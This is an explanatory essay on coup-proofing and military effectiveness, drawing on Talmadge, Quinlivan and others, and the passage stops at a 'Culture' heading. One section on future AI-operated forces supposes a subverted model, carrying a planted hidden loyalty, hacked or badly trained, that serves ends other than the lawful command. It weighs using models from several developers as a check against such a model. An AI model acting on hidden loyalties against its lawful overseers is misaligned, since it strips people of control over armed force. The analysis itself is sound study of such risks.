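# Coup-Proofing, Military Effectiveness and the Use of Several AI Models in One Armed Force

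## Why rulers divide their armies, and why the question arises for AI

Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for the measures a ruler takes to make a military coup less likely to happen or to succeed. Many of these measures divide the armed forces or keep their parts from working closely together, and scholars have long argued that an army under such constraints fights worse. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently proposed that a state whose forces rely on AI should take its models from several independent developers, so that nobody who subverts one model controls the whole force. This would also divide armed power for the sake of safety, and it may also make the force less effective in war.

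### What a coup is and how it succeeds

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to seize control of the state. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only open attempts to remove the chief executive by people within the state apparatus, civilian or military. Their definition excludes popular uprisings and invasions such as the Tanzanian campaign that drove out the Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979. An attempt need not cause any deaths to count, and it succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. The dataset lists 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Powell and Thyne still add to it, and a provisional entry records an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

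The plotters are usually few, and the outcome depends on what the rest of the officer corps does once the attempt begins. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000, argues that those officers face a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes the book's explanation that in such a game "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". An officer who backs the losers may be imprisoned or shot, and a divided army may mean civil war. So he joins the side he expects to win, which depends on what he thinks his colleagues will do. This is why plotters hurry to the radio station, and why they do better to announce that the army has already joined them than to explain their grievances, since the announcement comes true if enough officers believe it. Doubts about support can also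 make a coup fail. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had more force than Boris Yeltsin did, but they came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general account but disputes some of the conclusions Singh draws from it. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, where most of the officers he interviewed said their politics had little to do with whom they backed. In Germany in July 1944, by contrast, both sides assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow a coup while Hitler lived, and the coup lost support once officers heard that he had survived. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a television station and broadcast from it, but they failed after President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.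 Both cases still fit the account of a coup as a coordination problem, but an officer's guess about what his colleagues will do depends on what they believe in, and a single broadcast no longer decides the outcome.

### The ruler's dilemma

A ruler needs an army that can defeat a foreign enemy, but such an army can also overthrow the ruler. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver 2025) identifies the central concern of civil-military relations theory as how to have a force strong enough to protect the state and obedient enough not to threaten it. Coups produced more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a count cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015).

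McMahon and Slantchev built a small formal model of the dilemma, which also reveals a gap in it. A ruler picks a general of competence *θ* and gives him military resources *m*. Against an enemy of strength *T*, the general wins with probability *θm*/(*θm* + *T*). The ruler's defences have strength 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *θm*/(*θm* + 1). The dilemma, as people usually state it, is that better generals and bigger budgets raise both probabilities.

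However, a general who takes power must then face the enemy himself. Let *P* be his chance of beating that enemy and *Q* the chance that his coup succeeds. Let *b* be what he enjoys under the present ruler, on a scale where ruling the country himself is worth 1, and let *c* be what he loses by attempting a coup. Loyalty is then worth *bP* and a coup is worth *QP* − *c*, so he rebels only if *P*(*Q* − *b*) is greater than *c*. Suppose that *θm* is 4, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2, which makes *Q* 0.8. Against a weak enemy of strength 1, *P* is also 0.8, so *P*(*Q* − *b*) is 0.4 and he rebels. Against an enemy of strength 12, *P* drops to 0.25 and *P*(*Q* − *b*) to 0.125, so he stays loyal, because even if his coup succeeded he would probably lose power to the invader.

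A grave and obvious threat can therefore make a strong army safe to have. The problem returns when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, which McMahon and Slantchev think is normal. If the ruler prepares for a small threat, the army will be loyal but a large threat will overwhelm it. A ruler who prepares for a large threat still limits the army's strength out of fear, but makes it strong enough to rebel if the threat turns out to be small.

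### Coup-proofing and counterbalancing

Rulers who want to avoid that risk interfere with the army itself. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth, 2016) reviews the usual measures, most of which make it harder for officers to agree on a plot or carry one out. Rulers set up rival forces, so that no commander can act without considering what the others will do. They promote officers for loyalty rather than skill. They rotate commanders often to keep them from forming close ties with their troops. They limit joint exercises and contact between branches, since both would help officers coordinate against them. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011) sorts such interference into four areas (promotions, training, command and the handling of information). It adds that fearful rulers restrict training in general and concentrate command in their own hands.

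Scholars disagree about what counts as coup-proofing. Sudduth limits the term to measures that reduce the army's ability to mount a coup. She leaves out generous pay and budgets, which may content the officers for a while but also leave them better equipped to seize power. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, applies the word to any action a regime takes to prevent a military coup. He found that the regimes in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria all put relatives and co-religionists in critical posts, kept a second army beside the regular one, had several security agencies watch the soldiers and each other, and funded all of this. Surprisingly, they also encouraged expertise in the regular army. A ruler who fears a coup does not always want incompetent officers, and McMahon and Slantchev go further, arguing that he does better to hire able generals and give them fewer resources.

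Counterbalancing is the form of coup-proofing that divides armed power among rival organisations, such as an army and a separate guard. A Hamilton College notice about the work of Erica De Bruin, a political scientist there, describes it as dividing the state's coercive power among "multiple, overlapping security forces". This makes a coup harder to coordinate, because plotters in the army have to win over, or at least neutralise, a guard whose officers have a different commander and probably a grudge against the army.

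Counterbalancing is popular, but it is not certain to work and may protect rulers only partly. De Bruin argues in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that the rival forces breed resentment in the army, which can provoke new attempts, and also make an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. The findings of the statistical studies in Sudduth's review differ. One found fewer attempts and fewer successes where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but no effect from the number of separate organisations. Another found that attempts were least common at moderate levels of counterbalancing, and that counterbalancing had no effect on whether they succeeded.

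### Battlefield effectiveness

A ruler who divides the army gives up some battlefield effectiveness, which is how well a force turns its soldiers and weapons into success in combat. Talmadge breaks this down into three tasks: forming units that hold together, training them in basic tactics, and giving them the initiative and coordination that complex operations demand. The standard example of a complex operation is combined-arms manoeuvre, in which different kinds of troops, such as tanks, infantry and artillery, support one another as they move.

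If coup-proofing makes an army less effective, the army gets less out of its resources. One cannot test whether this happens by looking at who won, because victory also depends on wealth, numbers, terrain, allies and what each side is fighting for. Talmadge cites the Germans, who fought very well in both world wars and lost, and the Soviets, who fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 and won. Casualties alone are a poor measure too. An army may have few because it is skilled or because it ran away, and it may have many because its generals keep repeating a failed attack or because its soldiers are willing to fight to the death.

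### Forces that AI models would operate

An AI-operated force is one in which AI models, rather than human crews and staffs, make most fighting and command decisions. Such a force could be single-model, with all units running the same model, or mixed-model, with different units running models from different developers. In a mixed-model force, two neighboring drone brigades might run models from different companies.

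No armed force is close to either. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes American military AI as mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Those tools greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots. Other countries use AI in similar ways. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped it strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson. Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to find targets in satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Targeting worries critics most. *AI military targeting may move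 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that some critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 argued that the machines may outpace the people who are supposed to check the results.

General-purpose models have spread fastest in staff work. The Pentagon's secure platform, GenAI.mil, at first offered Google's Gemini. In September 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for some 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Later that month a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used the platform in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million were heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A choice of models on an office platform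 does not amount to a mixed-model force, because people use the models as chatbots and still make the decisions themselves.

A fully AI-operated force is therefore a projection, and Steckler expects considerable obstacles. The Pentagon's leaders want an "AI-first" force, but slow procurement, a weakened industrial base and entrenched habits stand in the way. A total war against an enemy of similar strength would lower most of these barriers. Autonomous physical machines are among the hardest parts of such a force to achieve.

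The projection is still worth thinking about in advance because it changes the coordination problem. Human plotters fail when too many officers doubt that the others will follow. A subverted model is one that serves its own ends, or someone other than the lawful command, because somebody planted a hidden loyalty in it, hacked it or trained it badly. In a single-model force, a subverted model could be in every unit, and there might be no undecided officers to persuade. Mixing models would restore some of the doubt, much as a separate guard does. But some units would then run a model other than the best one available, and units running different models would have to fight side by side. Both could make a mixed-model force less effective than a single-model force using the best available model.

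Two questions follow, and the evidence is much better for the first. It asks how much dividing a human force weakens it in battle, which historians and political scientists can study in past wars. The second, newer question is whether dividing an AI-operated force by model would weaken it as much. The only evidence on that comes from analogies with human armies, experiments with teams of AI agents, and the way armed forces buy AI now.

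## The case that coup-proofing loses battles

Some armies get little out of modern equipment, while poorer armies do well with less. Biddle and Zirkle (1996), in *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World*, compared the air defences of Iraq and North Vietnam and argued that how well a country uses advanced weapons depends on relations between its rulers and its officers. Those relations matter in air defence because radar operators, missile crews and fighter pilots have only minutes to pass information to one another, and a ruler who fears his officers has reasons to keep them from talking.

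### Good units that fight apart

Quinlivan also concluded that coup-proofing had weakened the forces of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, but he did not think it ruined every unit. A ruler gives his guard better weapons, higher pay and more privileges, so its soldiers stay longer, train more and are more confident. Effectiveness suffers at higher levels, when commanders try to combine units and use the right ones in the right place. A state with two armies is therefore weaker than a count of its tanks and brigades suggests, even if each brigade is sound.

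He traced this weakness to where rulers placed their best soldiers and weapons. Syria and Iraq concentrated their special forces in the formations that protected the regime, so the rest of the army could use them only if the ruler released them. The guard also became the reserve, the troops a commander holds back for the decisive moment, because the regular divisions were stationed along the borders and only the guard was free to move. In the 1973 war with Israel, the Syrian Republican Guards joined the battle as a single brigade, while the other Syrian forces fought in whole divisions. The Guards seem to have lost many of their tanks in one attack by two battalions, and the Israelis rated their performance "very mediocre".

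New weapons also reached the guard first. Shortly before the 1973 war, the Soviet Union sent several hundred T-62 tanks to both Egypt and Syria. Egypt gave them to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the fighting in Sinai. Syria gave them to the Republican Guards and two other divisions near the rear, and sent three infantry divisions into the opening assault without them. Those three had surprise and a careful plan, but the T-62s went in only later, in a series of desperate attempts to break through. Fear of a coup may not be the whole explanation, since the Syrians also meant to keep the divisions with T-62s fresh to exploit a breakthrough. A second army also doesn't always have this effect, since Saudi Arabia had one but gave its front-line troops the best equipment in the arsenal.

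Quinlivan thinks the two forces can succeed together in operations where their staffs have time to plan, the ruler trusts the commander, and information can pass between the forces as fast as events move. He thinks they will probably fail if they have to improvise quickly without a clear chain of command.

He also saw that coup-proofing can give a ruler a larger army. A ruler who armed only his own tribe or sect would have a small one, because a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply the 10,000 or so soldiers of one division, even if every man between 20 and 39 serves. With a loyal guard near the capital, the ruler can risk arming everyone else. An undivided army of the same size might fight better, but such a ruler would probably not dare to have one.

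### Promotion and training

Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, looked more closely at how rulers who fear a coup damage their own units by interfering with promotion, training, command and the handling of information.

Armies that prepare for conventional war promote officers who do well in battle or exercises and dismiss those who do badly. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that many rulers who fear a coup not only favour loyal officers but also remove others because they are competent. An officer who wins battles can also plan a conspiracy, and his troops and colleagues may follow him. The officers who remain cannot teach their men even basic tactics, such as handling weapons and using the ground for cover. They are even worse at planning complex operations, and soldiers who think their commander will waste their lives have less reason to stand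 and fight.

Training is dangerous to a ruler because an exercise gives officers an excuse to move tanks and ammunition to places from which they could seize the capital. He may therefore ban live fire, or limit how many units can practise together. If he bans only large exercises, Talmadge expects the army to keep its basic tactics, since companies and battalions still practise them. It will struggle with combined-arms operations, because its tanks, infantry and artillery have never rehearsed together. If he restricts small exercises too, the army will also lose its basic skills.

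This gives her a rough scale. The Israeli army of 1967 could carry out everything from basic tactics to complex operations. Egypt's army in 1973 and China's in its 1979 war with Vietnam had a mixture of good and bad practices, and managed basic tactics but little more. The Soviet army just after Stalin's purges of the late 1930s could barely manage basic tactics. An army in that state may still hold together for a time, because its soldiers know their officers will shoot them if they run.

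Talmadge contradicts Quinlivan on training. Quinlivan thought that the three regimes he studied encouraged military expertise partly because it protected them. In his account, a skilled officer knows how much force he would need to defeat the guard, so he wants more units in the plot and a detailed plan. Both require more messages between plotters, which makes the security services more likely to notice. The two may partly be discussing different kinds of training. Quinlivan points to military academies and staff colleges, and a ruler can send his officers to a good staff college while forbidding them to exercise a division near the capital. But the two accounts still conflict over whether a frightened ruler wants capable men in command.

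### Command, information and coordination

An effective army has a single chain of command but lets officers in the field make many decisions themselves. A ruler who fears a coup instead makes even small tactical decisions himself and divides the remaining authority among commanders who answer to him separately. He may also set up private channels to important units, so that a battalion receives orders from both its own general and the palace.

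When command is duplicated in this way, soldiers with two sets of orders have to find out which to follow. Officers who need approval to act wait for it while the enemy moves. An army like this can still hold a trench or carry out an attack the ruler approved in advance, since neither requires many new decisions. It does much worse when a gap opens in the enemy line and someone has to send troops through it within the hour.

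Limits on contact between officers also stop them comparing reports from the front, and the ruler's informers make them wary of talking to neighbouring units. Officers avoid sending bad news upwards too, because the ruler may punish whoever brings it. A unit may then learn that the enemy has broken through beside it only when it is attacked from the side. Headquarters plans the next battle on false reports, and the ruler may not learn why he lost the last one. Talmadge therefore doubts that such armies can correct their own faults.

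Coup-proofing weakens coordination. In a combined-arms attack, the artillery must stop firing just before the infantry arrives, and the tanks must know where the infantry is. This requires junior officers to react to what they see and senior officers to plan how the units work together. In a heavily coup-proofed army, junior officers are not allowed to act on their own, and senior officers do not control all the units.

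This example uses invented numbers. Two neighbouring battalions, one from the army and one from the ruler's guard, hold the same stretch of front. Each is four levels below the palace, with a brigade, a division and a force headquarters in between. The army battalion comes under attack and needs supporting fire from the guard's artillery. Its request goes up four levels to the palace and then down four levels to the guard battalion, a total of eight handovers. If each handover takes 20 minutes, the order reaches the guns after 2 hours and 40 minutes. One call would be enough if the battalions had a direct link.

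The delay depends on how far above the two units their lowest shared commander is. If he is *n* levels above both, the request passes through 2*n* handovers, so two battalions in the same brigade would need only two, or 40 minutes. Counterbalancing makes *n* as large as it can be, because nobody below the ruler commands both forces. The ruler wants this separation because it also makes it hard for the two battalion commanders to agree to march on the palace. He can shorten the delay by approving some requests in advance, but only for situations his staff foresaw.

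### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge tested her account on two pairs of countries at war. One pair, North and South Vietnam, suited the test because both were poor, rural and authoritarian, had recently emerged from French rule, and had populations of about the same size. Politicians also interfered heavily in both armies. The South had enormous American aid as well. To keep American firepower out of the comparison, she examined major ground battles between 1962 and 1975 in which the United States played little or no part.

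South Vietnam's rulers had good reason to fear their officers. In 1954 the head of the army boasted that he could start a coup with a telephone call. Ngo Dinh Diem, who led the country from 1955, survived an assassination attempt in 1957 and a coup attempt in 1960. Two pilots bombed his palace in 1962, and a coup removed him in November 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who became president after a series of military governments, had taken part in coup plots.

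South Vietnam's army showed all four practices in the form that Talmadge associates with fear of a coup. The chief American adviser complained in 1957 that officers who did their jobs well were moved to other duties. A South Vietnamese general later said that Thieu kept good men out of senior posts because he expected them to overthrow him. The Americans gave training high priority and paid for much of it, but the army sent unwanted commanders to run its military schools. In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of its combat battalions did no training, and only 4 per cent did a month or more.

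Diem gave orders from the palace directly to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and Thieu both kept separate chains of command for the paratroops, the marines and the rangers, so that if one force rebelled they could call on the others. As a result, these forces struggled to communicate or act together in battle. An American army study described "conflicting, duplicating chains of command and communication". Diem's brother ran a secret party with so many informers on the generals' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staff officers. The party broke up after Diem's fall, but Thieu kept watching his officers and forbade even informal communication among them.

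The North's leaders interfered just as much, but they faced almost no risk of a coup and wanted to conquer the South, so they used their control to demand hard training and competent officers. When military training and political education competed for time, military training almost always came first. In the battles Talmadge studied, the North's troops generally fought much better.

The exception among Southern divisions was the 1st, which guarded the area next to the North Vietnamese border, too far from Saigon to be of much use to plotters. The government let it promote, train and command more like an army preparing for war, and Talmadge found almost no difference between its performance and that of Northern units. Its men had no communist indoctrination, and they depended on the Americans as much as other Southern soldiers did. Because so much else was the same, the comparison is strong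 evidence that these practices mattered. But this is only one division, and it may have learned lessons from being next to the enemy that others never had to learn.

### Iran and Iraq

The Iran-Iraq War, which began when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, makes it possible to compare one country at different times. Iran was richer and had three times as many people, while Iraq had stronger allies and more and better weapons. Neither made good use of its advantages, and from about 1982 to 1986 the war was a bloody deadlock. Talmadge blames the practices that both regimes had imposed on their armies.

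Iran's army got worse as the war with Iraq went on. In the first battles, the best Iranian units came from the regular army, which the Americans had trained under the Shah in the 1970s. The new Islamic government distrusted that army and wrongly credited its own revolutionary fighters with the early successes. It pushed the regulars aside and relied on volunteers who were willing to die but had little tactical skill. It never managed to combine the two forces.

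Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 with an army built to prevent coups. An article in War on the Rocks that applies Talmadge's framework describes Iraq at the time as having internal security problems and few serious threats from abroad. Its Republican Guard was a single large brigade assigned to protect the regime. When the invading troops could not drive the Iranian infantry out of Khorramshahr, Saddam Hussein sent in the Guard and a special forces brigade, and the city fell. Even then, according to Quinlivan, part of the Guard returned to Baghdad to protect the regime. The ruling party's militia, which may have numbered 650,000 at one point, had little training and often collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

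In 1986 Saddam began to treat the Guard differently. Talmadge describes its new practices as very close to those of an effective army, though Saddam kept the old ones for other units. The Guard had grown to about seven brigades by then. In March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and party officials to discuss the danger that Iraq's defensive strategy would lose the war. Quinlivan recounts that the Guard then expanded to 28 brigades. It could no longer recruit only from Saddam's home region, so it took men from many communities. The regime moved capable officers and soldiers into it and drafted college students to fill the ranks. In 1988 Iraq won several battles in quick succession, with the Guard at the centre of the attack, and the war ended.

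This is the most telling of Talmadge's cases because many of the usual explanations for Iraq's poor performance still applied. The country had the same ruler and culture, and the army had gained little independence, yet some of its troops fought far better than they had two years earlier, and better than Iraqi units under the old practices. However, other things also changed. The Guard took good men from the rest of the army, so part of its improvement may have come from weakening other units, and the meeting in March 1987 also decided on more gas attacks. McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, uses the same war to argue that a ruler can safely give more power to troops whose loyalty he trusts, which would make political appointments less harmful than Talmadge thinks.

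Saddam also kept the Guard separate from the regular army, and its growth made it a stronger counterweight. The two forces cooperated in the offensives of 1988, which fits Quinlivan's view that divided forces can succeed in carefully planned operations. But they were still far from integrated in August 1990. Iraq's chief of staff at the time said the Guard invaded Kuwait that month without his knowledge.

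### Why rulers accept the cost

Talmadge argues that rulers adopt these practices, even at the risk of losing battles, because they organise their armies against whichever threat to their rule seems greatest and closest. For many of them, that is a coup. Coups happen fast, and a ruler who underestimates the danger rarely gets a chance to correct the mistake. Protests and insurgencies usually take longer to bring a government down, and even a foreign invasion often leaves some time to adapt. So a ruler who faces both a hostile neighbour and disloyal officers will usually deal with the officers first. A ruler who fears neither has little reason to put the army through hard training.

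This explanation could easily become circular if a scholar infers a ruler's fear from how he treats his army and then uses that fear to explain the treatment. In her earlier work, Talmadge took rulers' fears as given and thought it very hard to predict which practices they would choose. Her 2016 article offers two signs that a scholar can check beforehand: whether the regime has strong institutions, such as a ruling party that can settle who governs next, and the history between rulers and officers, above all whether anyone has attempted a coup within living memory. North Vietnam had a strong ruling party, while South Vietnam under Diem had weak institutions and a rebellious officer corps. The article presents this comparison as a first check of the theory, and a comparison of only two countries can't establish much more.

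The theory also predicts that rulers will change their military practices when the greatest threat to them changes. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) uses declassified documents to trace Iraq's late improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the dangers he faced. Stalin, too, moved towards practices better suited to war once Nazi Germany became the greatest threat to his rule, and the Soviet army improved somewhat, helped by Allied aid. McMahon and Slantchev's model likewise implies that a grave foreign threat makes a strong army safer for the ruler. But Talmadge finds that rulers respond slowly and often only in part. The Saigon government faced conquest and still treated most of its army as a danger, partly because it expected the Americans to protect it.

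In theory, a ruler could avoid most of the harm to military effectiveness by setting up a rival force, a practice called counterbalancing, and leaving the regular army free to train, promote on merit and share information. Talmadge doubts that a ruler who seriously fears a coup would rely on this, because even a good rival force might not beat an effective professional army. The Soviet Union had an armed security service and Iran had the Revolutionary Guards, but both regimes also interfered with their regular armies. Her cases therefore show the combined effect of several practices, and are much weaker evidence of the effect of counterbalancing alone. Iraq's Republican Guard after 1986 comes closest to separating these effects. It stayed apart from the regular army but prepared for war in most other respects, and it fought well.

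## How large is the cost, and is it coup-proofing that causes it?

Talmadge's cases show how coup-proofing can weaken an army, but a few chosen wars can't show how much it usually does so. To estimate that, researchers need many wars, a measure of how far each country had coup-proofed its army, and a measure of how well the army fought. Both measures are hard to construct, and some of the disagreement about the size of the effect comes from scholars' choice of measures.

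### Counting rival forces

The usual measure of counterbalancing comes from the study of party systems, where political scientists use it to count the parties that matter. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the shares of a country's ground combat troops that belong to each armed organisation. The effective number of rival organisations is then

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

Suppose the army has 60 per cent of the troops, a presidential guard 30 per cent and an armed police force 10 per cent. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so *N* is about 2.2. A plain count would give 3, but the police are too few to be a full counterweight. Three forces of equal size would score 3, while an army with 90 per cent of the troops and two rivals with 5 per cent each would score about 1.2.

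Countries with high scores tend to be among those with the greatest risk of a coup, so the score seems to reflect coup-proofing, but it also reflects other reasons for having several ground forces. A country with 450,000 soldiers and 170,000 marines, roughly the American proportions, would score about 1.7, although the US does not keep its Marine Corps as a guard against the army. Many countries have several ground forces because each specialises in a different task, which may well make them more effective.

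Other kinds of coup-proofing leave the score unchanged. A ruler can split command within one army, as South Vietnam's presidents did, or keep the army tiny. Powell (2012) notes in *Coups and Conflict* that the newly independent United States soon cut its army to 80 privates guarding stores at two posts, because many politicians thought a standing army was dangerous to liberty. That army would score 1, the same as a large and united one.

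### Deaths and defeats

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing harms soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units. They expected a country to fight worse the more it coup-proofed relative to its opponent, and tested this on pairs of attackers and defenders. According to Sudduth's summary, the more the attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each defending soldier who died.

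An attacker that loses 300 men and kills 200 has a ratio of losses to kills of 1.5. If a more heavily coup-proofed army loses 600 men to kill 200, its ratio is 3. This ratio measures battlefield effectiveness more closely than a record of who won.

However, the ratio can understate the effectiveness of armies that tolerate heavy losses. In *Roundtable 9-9* (Downes, Green and colleagues, 2017), a discussion of Jasen Castillo's book *Endurance and War*, Talmadge points out that some armies have been effective precisely because they would accept enormous casualties. North Vietnam lost roughly ten men in combat for every American it killed, yet it outlasted the United States. Castillo argues that regimes with tight control over society produce armies that keep fighting when they are losing, even where political interference makes them clumsy, as in Stalin's Red Army. If the regimes that coup-proof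 heavily are also the ones that can make soldiers advance under fire, some of the deaths in Pilster and Böhmelt's data reflect that ability rather than poor skill.

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, used defeat instead. They also wanted a better measure of relations between rulers and officers than the common one, whether a country has had a recent coup. By that measure, the United States and Iraq were alike when they fought in 1991, because neither had had a recent coup. But the United States had a strong norm against military interference in politics, while Saddam had purged anyone capable of unseating him.

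Their data set covers states that fought interstate wars over about a century. It has answers to thirteen questions about each state at the time of the war, such as whether an intelligence agency watched the regular army and whether civilian leaders and officers had a regular forum for exchanging information. They found states that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a large role in internal affairs, were substantially less likely to win, even after adjusting for regime type and material capabilities.

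Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that militaries that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose as those that did not. Militaries with a significant role in domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of others. Neither ideological training nor the presence of paramilitary forces had a significant effect on who won.

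A threefold difference is large, but the review also reports that every military that excluded officers in this way lost within six months, which is a reason for caution. Comparisons in which every case on one side has the same outcome usually rest on few cases. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Iraq, which chose officers for loyalty and fought Iran for eight years, so it may apply to a narrower group of armies than the wording suggests.

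### Rulers who make up for a weak army

Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue that rulers who know coup-proofing has weakened their armies turn to alliances and weapons of mass destruction, which offer protection without giving their generals stronger conventional forces. They tested this on worldwide data from 1970 to 2001, and Sudduth reports that the data supported it. An ally's forces are safer for the ruler because plotters at home cannot easily use them to seize power. Saddam's chemical weapons also fit the argument, since he feared that enlarging his conventional forces to face Iran would endanger him at home.

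This is indirect evidence that coup-proofing weakens armies. It suggests that rulers expect their armies to fight badly, but it doesn't show how badly. Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler with a powerful protector, as in South Vietnam, can divide his army at less risk.

If rulers do compensate in this way, studies of victory and defeat may understate the damage that coup-proofing does. An army in poor condition can be on the winning side because of an ally, or may never have to fight because its ruler's nerve gas deters attack.

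### Rulers in the laboratory

Bausch used laboratory experiments to assign the threat of a coup at random, which nobody does with countries. Participants played in groups that fought a war every round. One member of each group was the leader and chose a general to run the war, and everyone in the group gained from a victory. In some groups the leader's position was safe, in others the leader faced elections, and in others a general could attempt a coup. Bausch based the chance that a coup would succeed on the historical record, in which about half do.

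One experiment tested whether leaders would choose a loyal general over a more capable one. The other tested whether they would rotate generals, who became more capable the longer they commanded. Leaders who faced coups did both more often than leaders who were safe or who faced elections, even though this made their group less likely to win and they shared in the loss.

This is good evidence that the danger of a coup causes leaders to choose worse commanders. It also goes against part of McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which the ruler's dilemma depends on the general knowing more about the enemy than the ruler does. Bausch's leaders gave up military strength even though nobody disagreed about the threat.

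The experiments can't show how much strength a real army loses, because Bausch set how much a general's ability affected the chance of victory. In a real war, that effect depends on the staff, the troops and the enemy.

### Weak states and chosen wars

A poor state with bad schools and corrupt officials may suffer coups, coup-proof its army and fight badly, all for the same underlying reasons. Coup-proofing would then be correlated with defeat without causing it. In an invented example, 100 weak states lose 60 per cent of their wars, 100 strong states lose 30 per cent, and coup-proofing makes no difference to either group. If 80 of the weak states and 20 of the strong ones coup-proof, and each state fights one war, the coup-proofed states will lose 54 wars, one and a half times as many as the 36 lost by the others.

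State weakness could explain the whole threefold difference only if weak states lost at least three times as often as strong ones and were at least three times as common among states that coup-proof as among those that don't. Narang and Talmadge also adjusted for material capabilities, which should remove part of the problem, though probably not the effects of corruption or bad schools. Comparisons within one country are better evidence against this explanation. Iraq's army fought better in 1988 than in 1986, although the state had not become well run, and South Vietnam's 1st Division fought better than other divisions serving the same weak government.

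The timing of coup-proofing also makes its effect on fighting ability hard to measure. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, 2025) compared changes in counterbalancing in dictatorships that had a failed coup with changes in those that did not. It found that dictators counterbalanced moderately more after a failed coup. An army that has just been through a failed coup has probably lost officers to arrest and dismissal, and those who remain have reason to distrust one another. It would fight worse for a while even if the ruler never created a rival force, so a statistical study could wrongly attribute the damage to the rival force.

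Coup-proofing is also an unreliable sign of how much a ruler fears a coup. *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* argues that rulers become less likely to weaken their armies as the risk of a coup rises, because officers can threaten to stage one first. The rulers at greatest risk may therefore have the fewest visible safeguards. If politics has left their armies in a bad state, researchers will count those armies as having no coup-proofing and underestimate its cost.

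Rulers also choose many of their wars. Powell found that coup-proofing discourages leaders from starting disputes with other states. A coup-proofed army may then fight more often in wars that an enemy started, presumably because the enemy expected to win. This would make the army look worse than it is. But a cautious ruler who attacks only weak neighbours will make the army look better than it is. Sudduth describes research suggesting that rulers who coup-proof face little danger at home after a defeat, since few people are left who can punish them, and this might make them less cautious. It isn't clear which of these effects is largest.

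### Loyalty without weakness

Reiter argued in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that rulers can secure political control of their armies without losing fighting power. If he is right, only some methods of control weaken an army, and rulers can choose others.

McMahon and Slantchev's model shows how this could work. In the earlier example, the general who faced a weak enemy rebelled because *P*(*Q* − *b*) was 0.4, more than the 0.2 he would lose by attempting a coup. If the ruler doubles the general's benefits, *b*, from 0.3 to 0.6 without changing his ability or the number of his troops, *P*(*Q* − *b*) falls to 0.16 and he stays loyal.

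The reply is that generosity is hard to keep up. Sudduth reviews work arguing that officers may attempt a coup when they expect a ruler to cut what he has promised them, and that they may misjudge his plans because dictators' intentions are hard to read. Statistical studies also link higher military spending to a greater chance that a coup succeeds. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* argues that American training of foreign soldiers can lead to more coup attempts, and more successful ones, where civilian institutions are weak. The United States trained about 76,400 students from 154 countries in the 2015 fiscal year.

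McMahon thinks that loyalty appointments, which fill the army with people who have ties to the regime, make armies in coup-prone states stronger. A ruler who trusts his officers has less need to withhold resources from them, divide their forces or restrict their freedom to act. These officers can also be capable, because families close to a regime usually have the best access to schooling and health care.

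He argues that other scholars reach the opposite conclusion because they compare these armies with those of stable democracies, which face almost no risk of a coup. He likens this to judging a medicine by whether the patients who take it are as healthy as people who were never ill. In his view, the right comparison is with other armies that might rebel. He compares Iraq's Republican Guard, which was full of men with ties to the regime, with its regular army, which had fewer such men and fought worse.

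The objection to the usual comparison is a good one and applies to Narang and Talmadge's threefold difference, which includes countries of every kind. But the Iraqi case fits McMahon's argument poorly, because the Guard improved most when it began to recruit beyond Saddam's home region. The Guard also took good men from the regular army, and a favoured force can fight better than other units while the armed forces as a whole are worse off.

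### Culture

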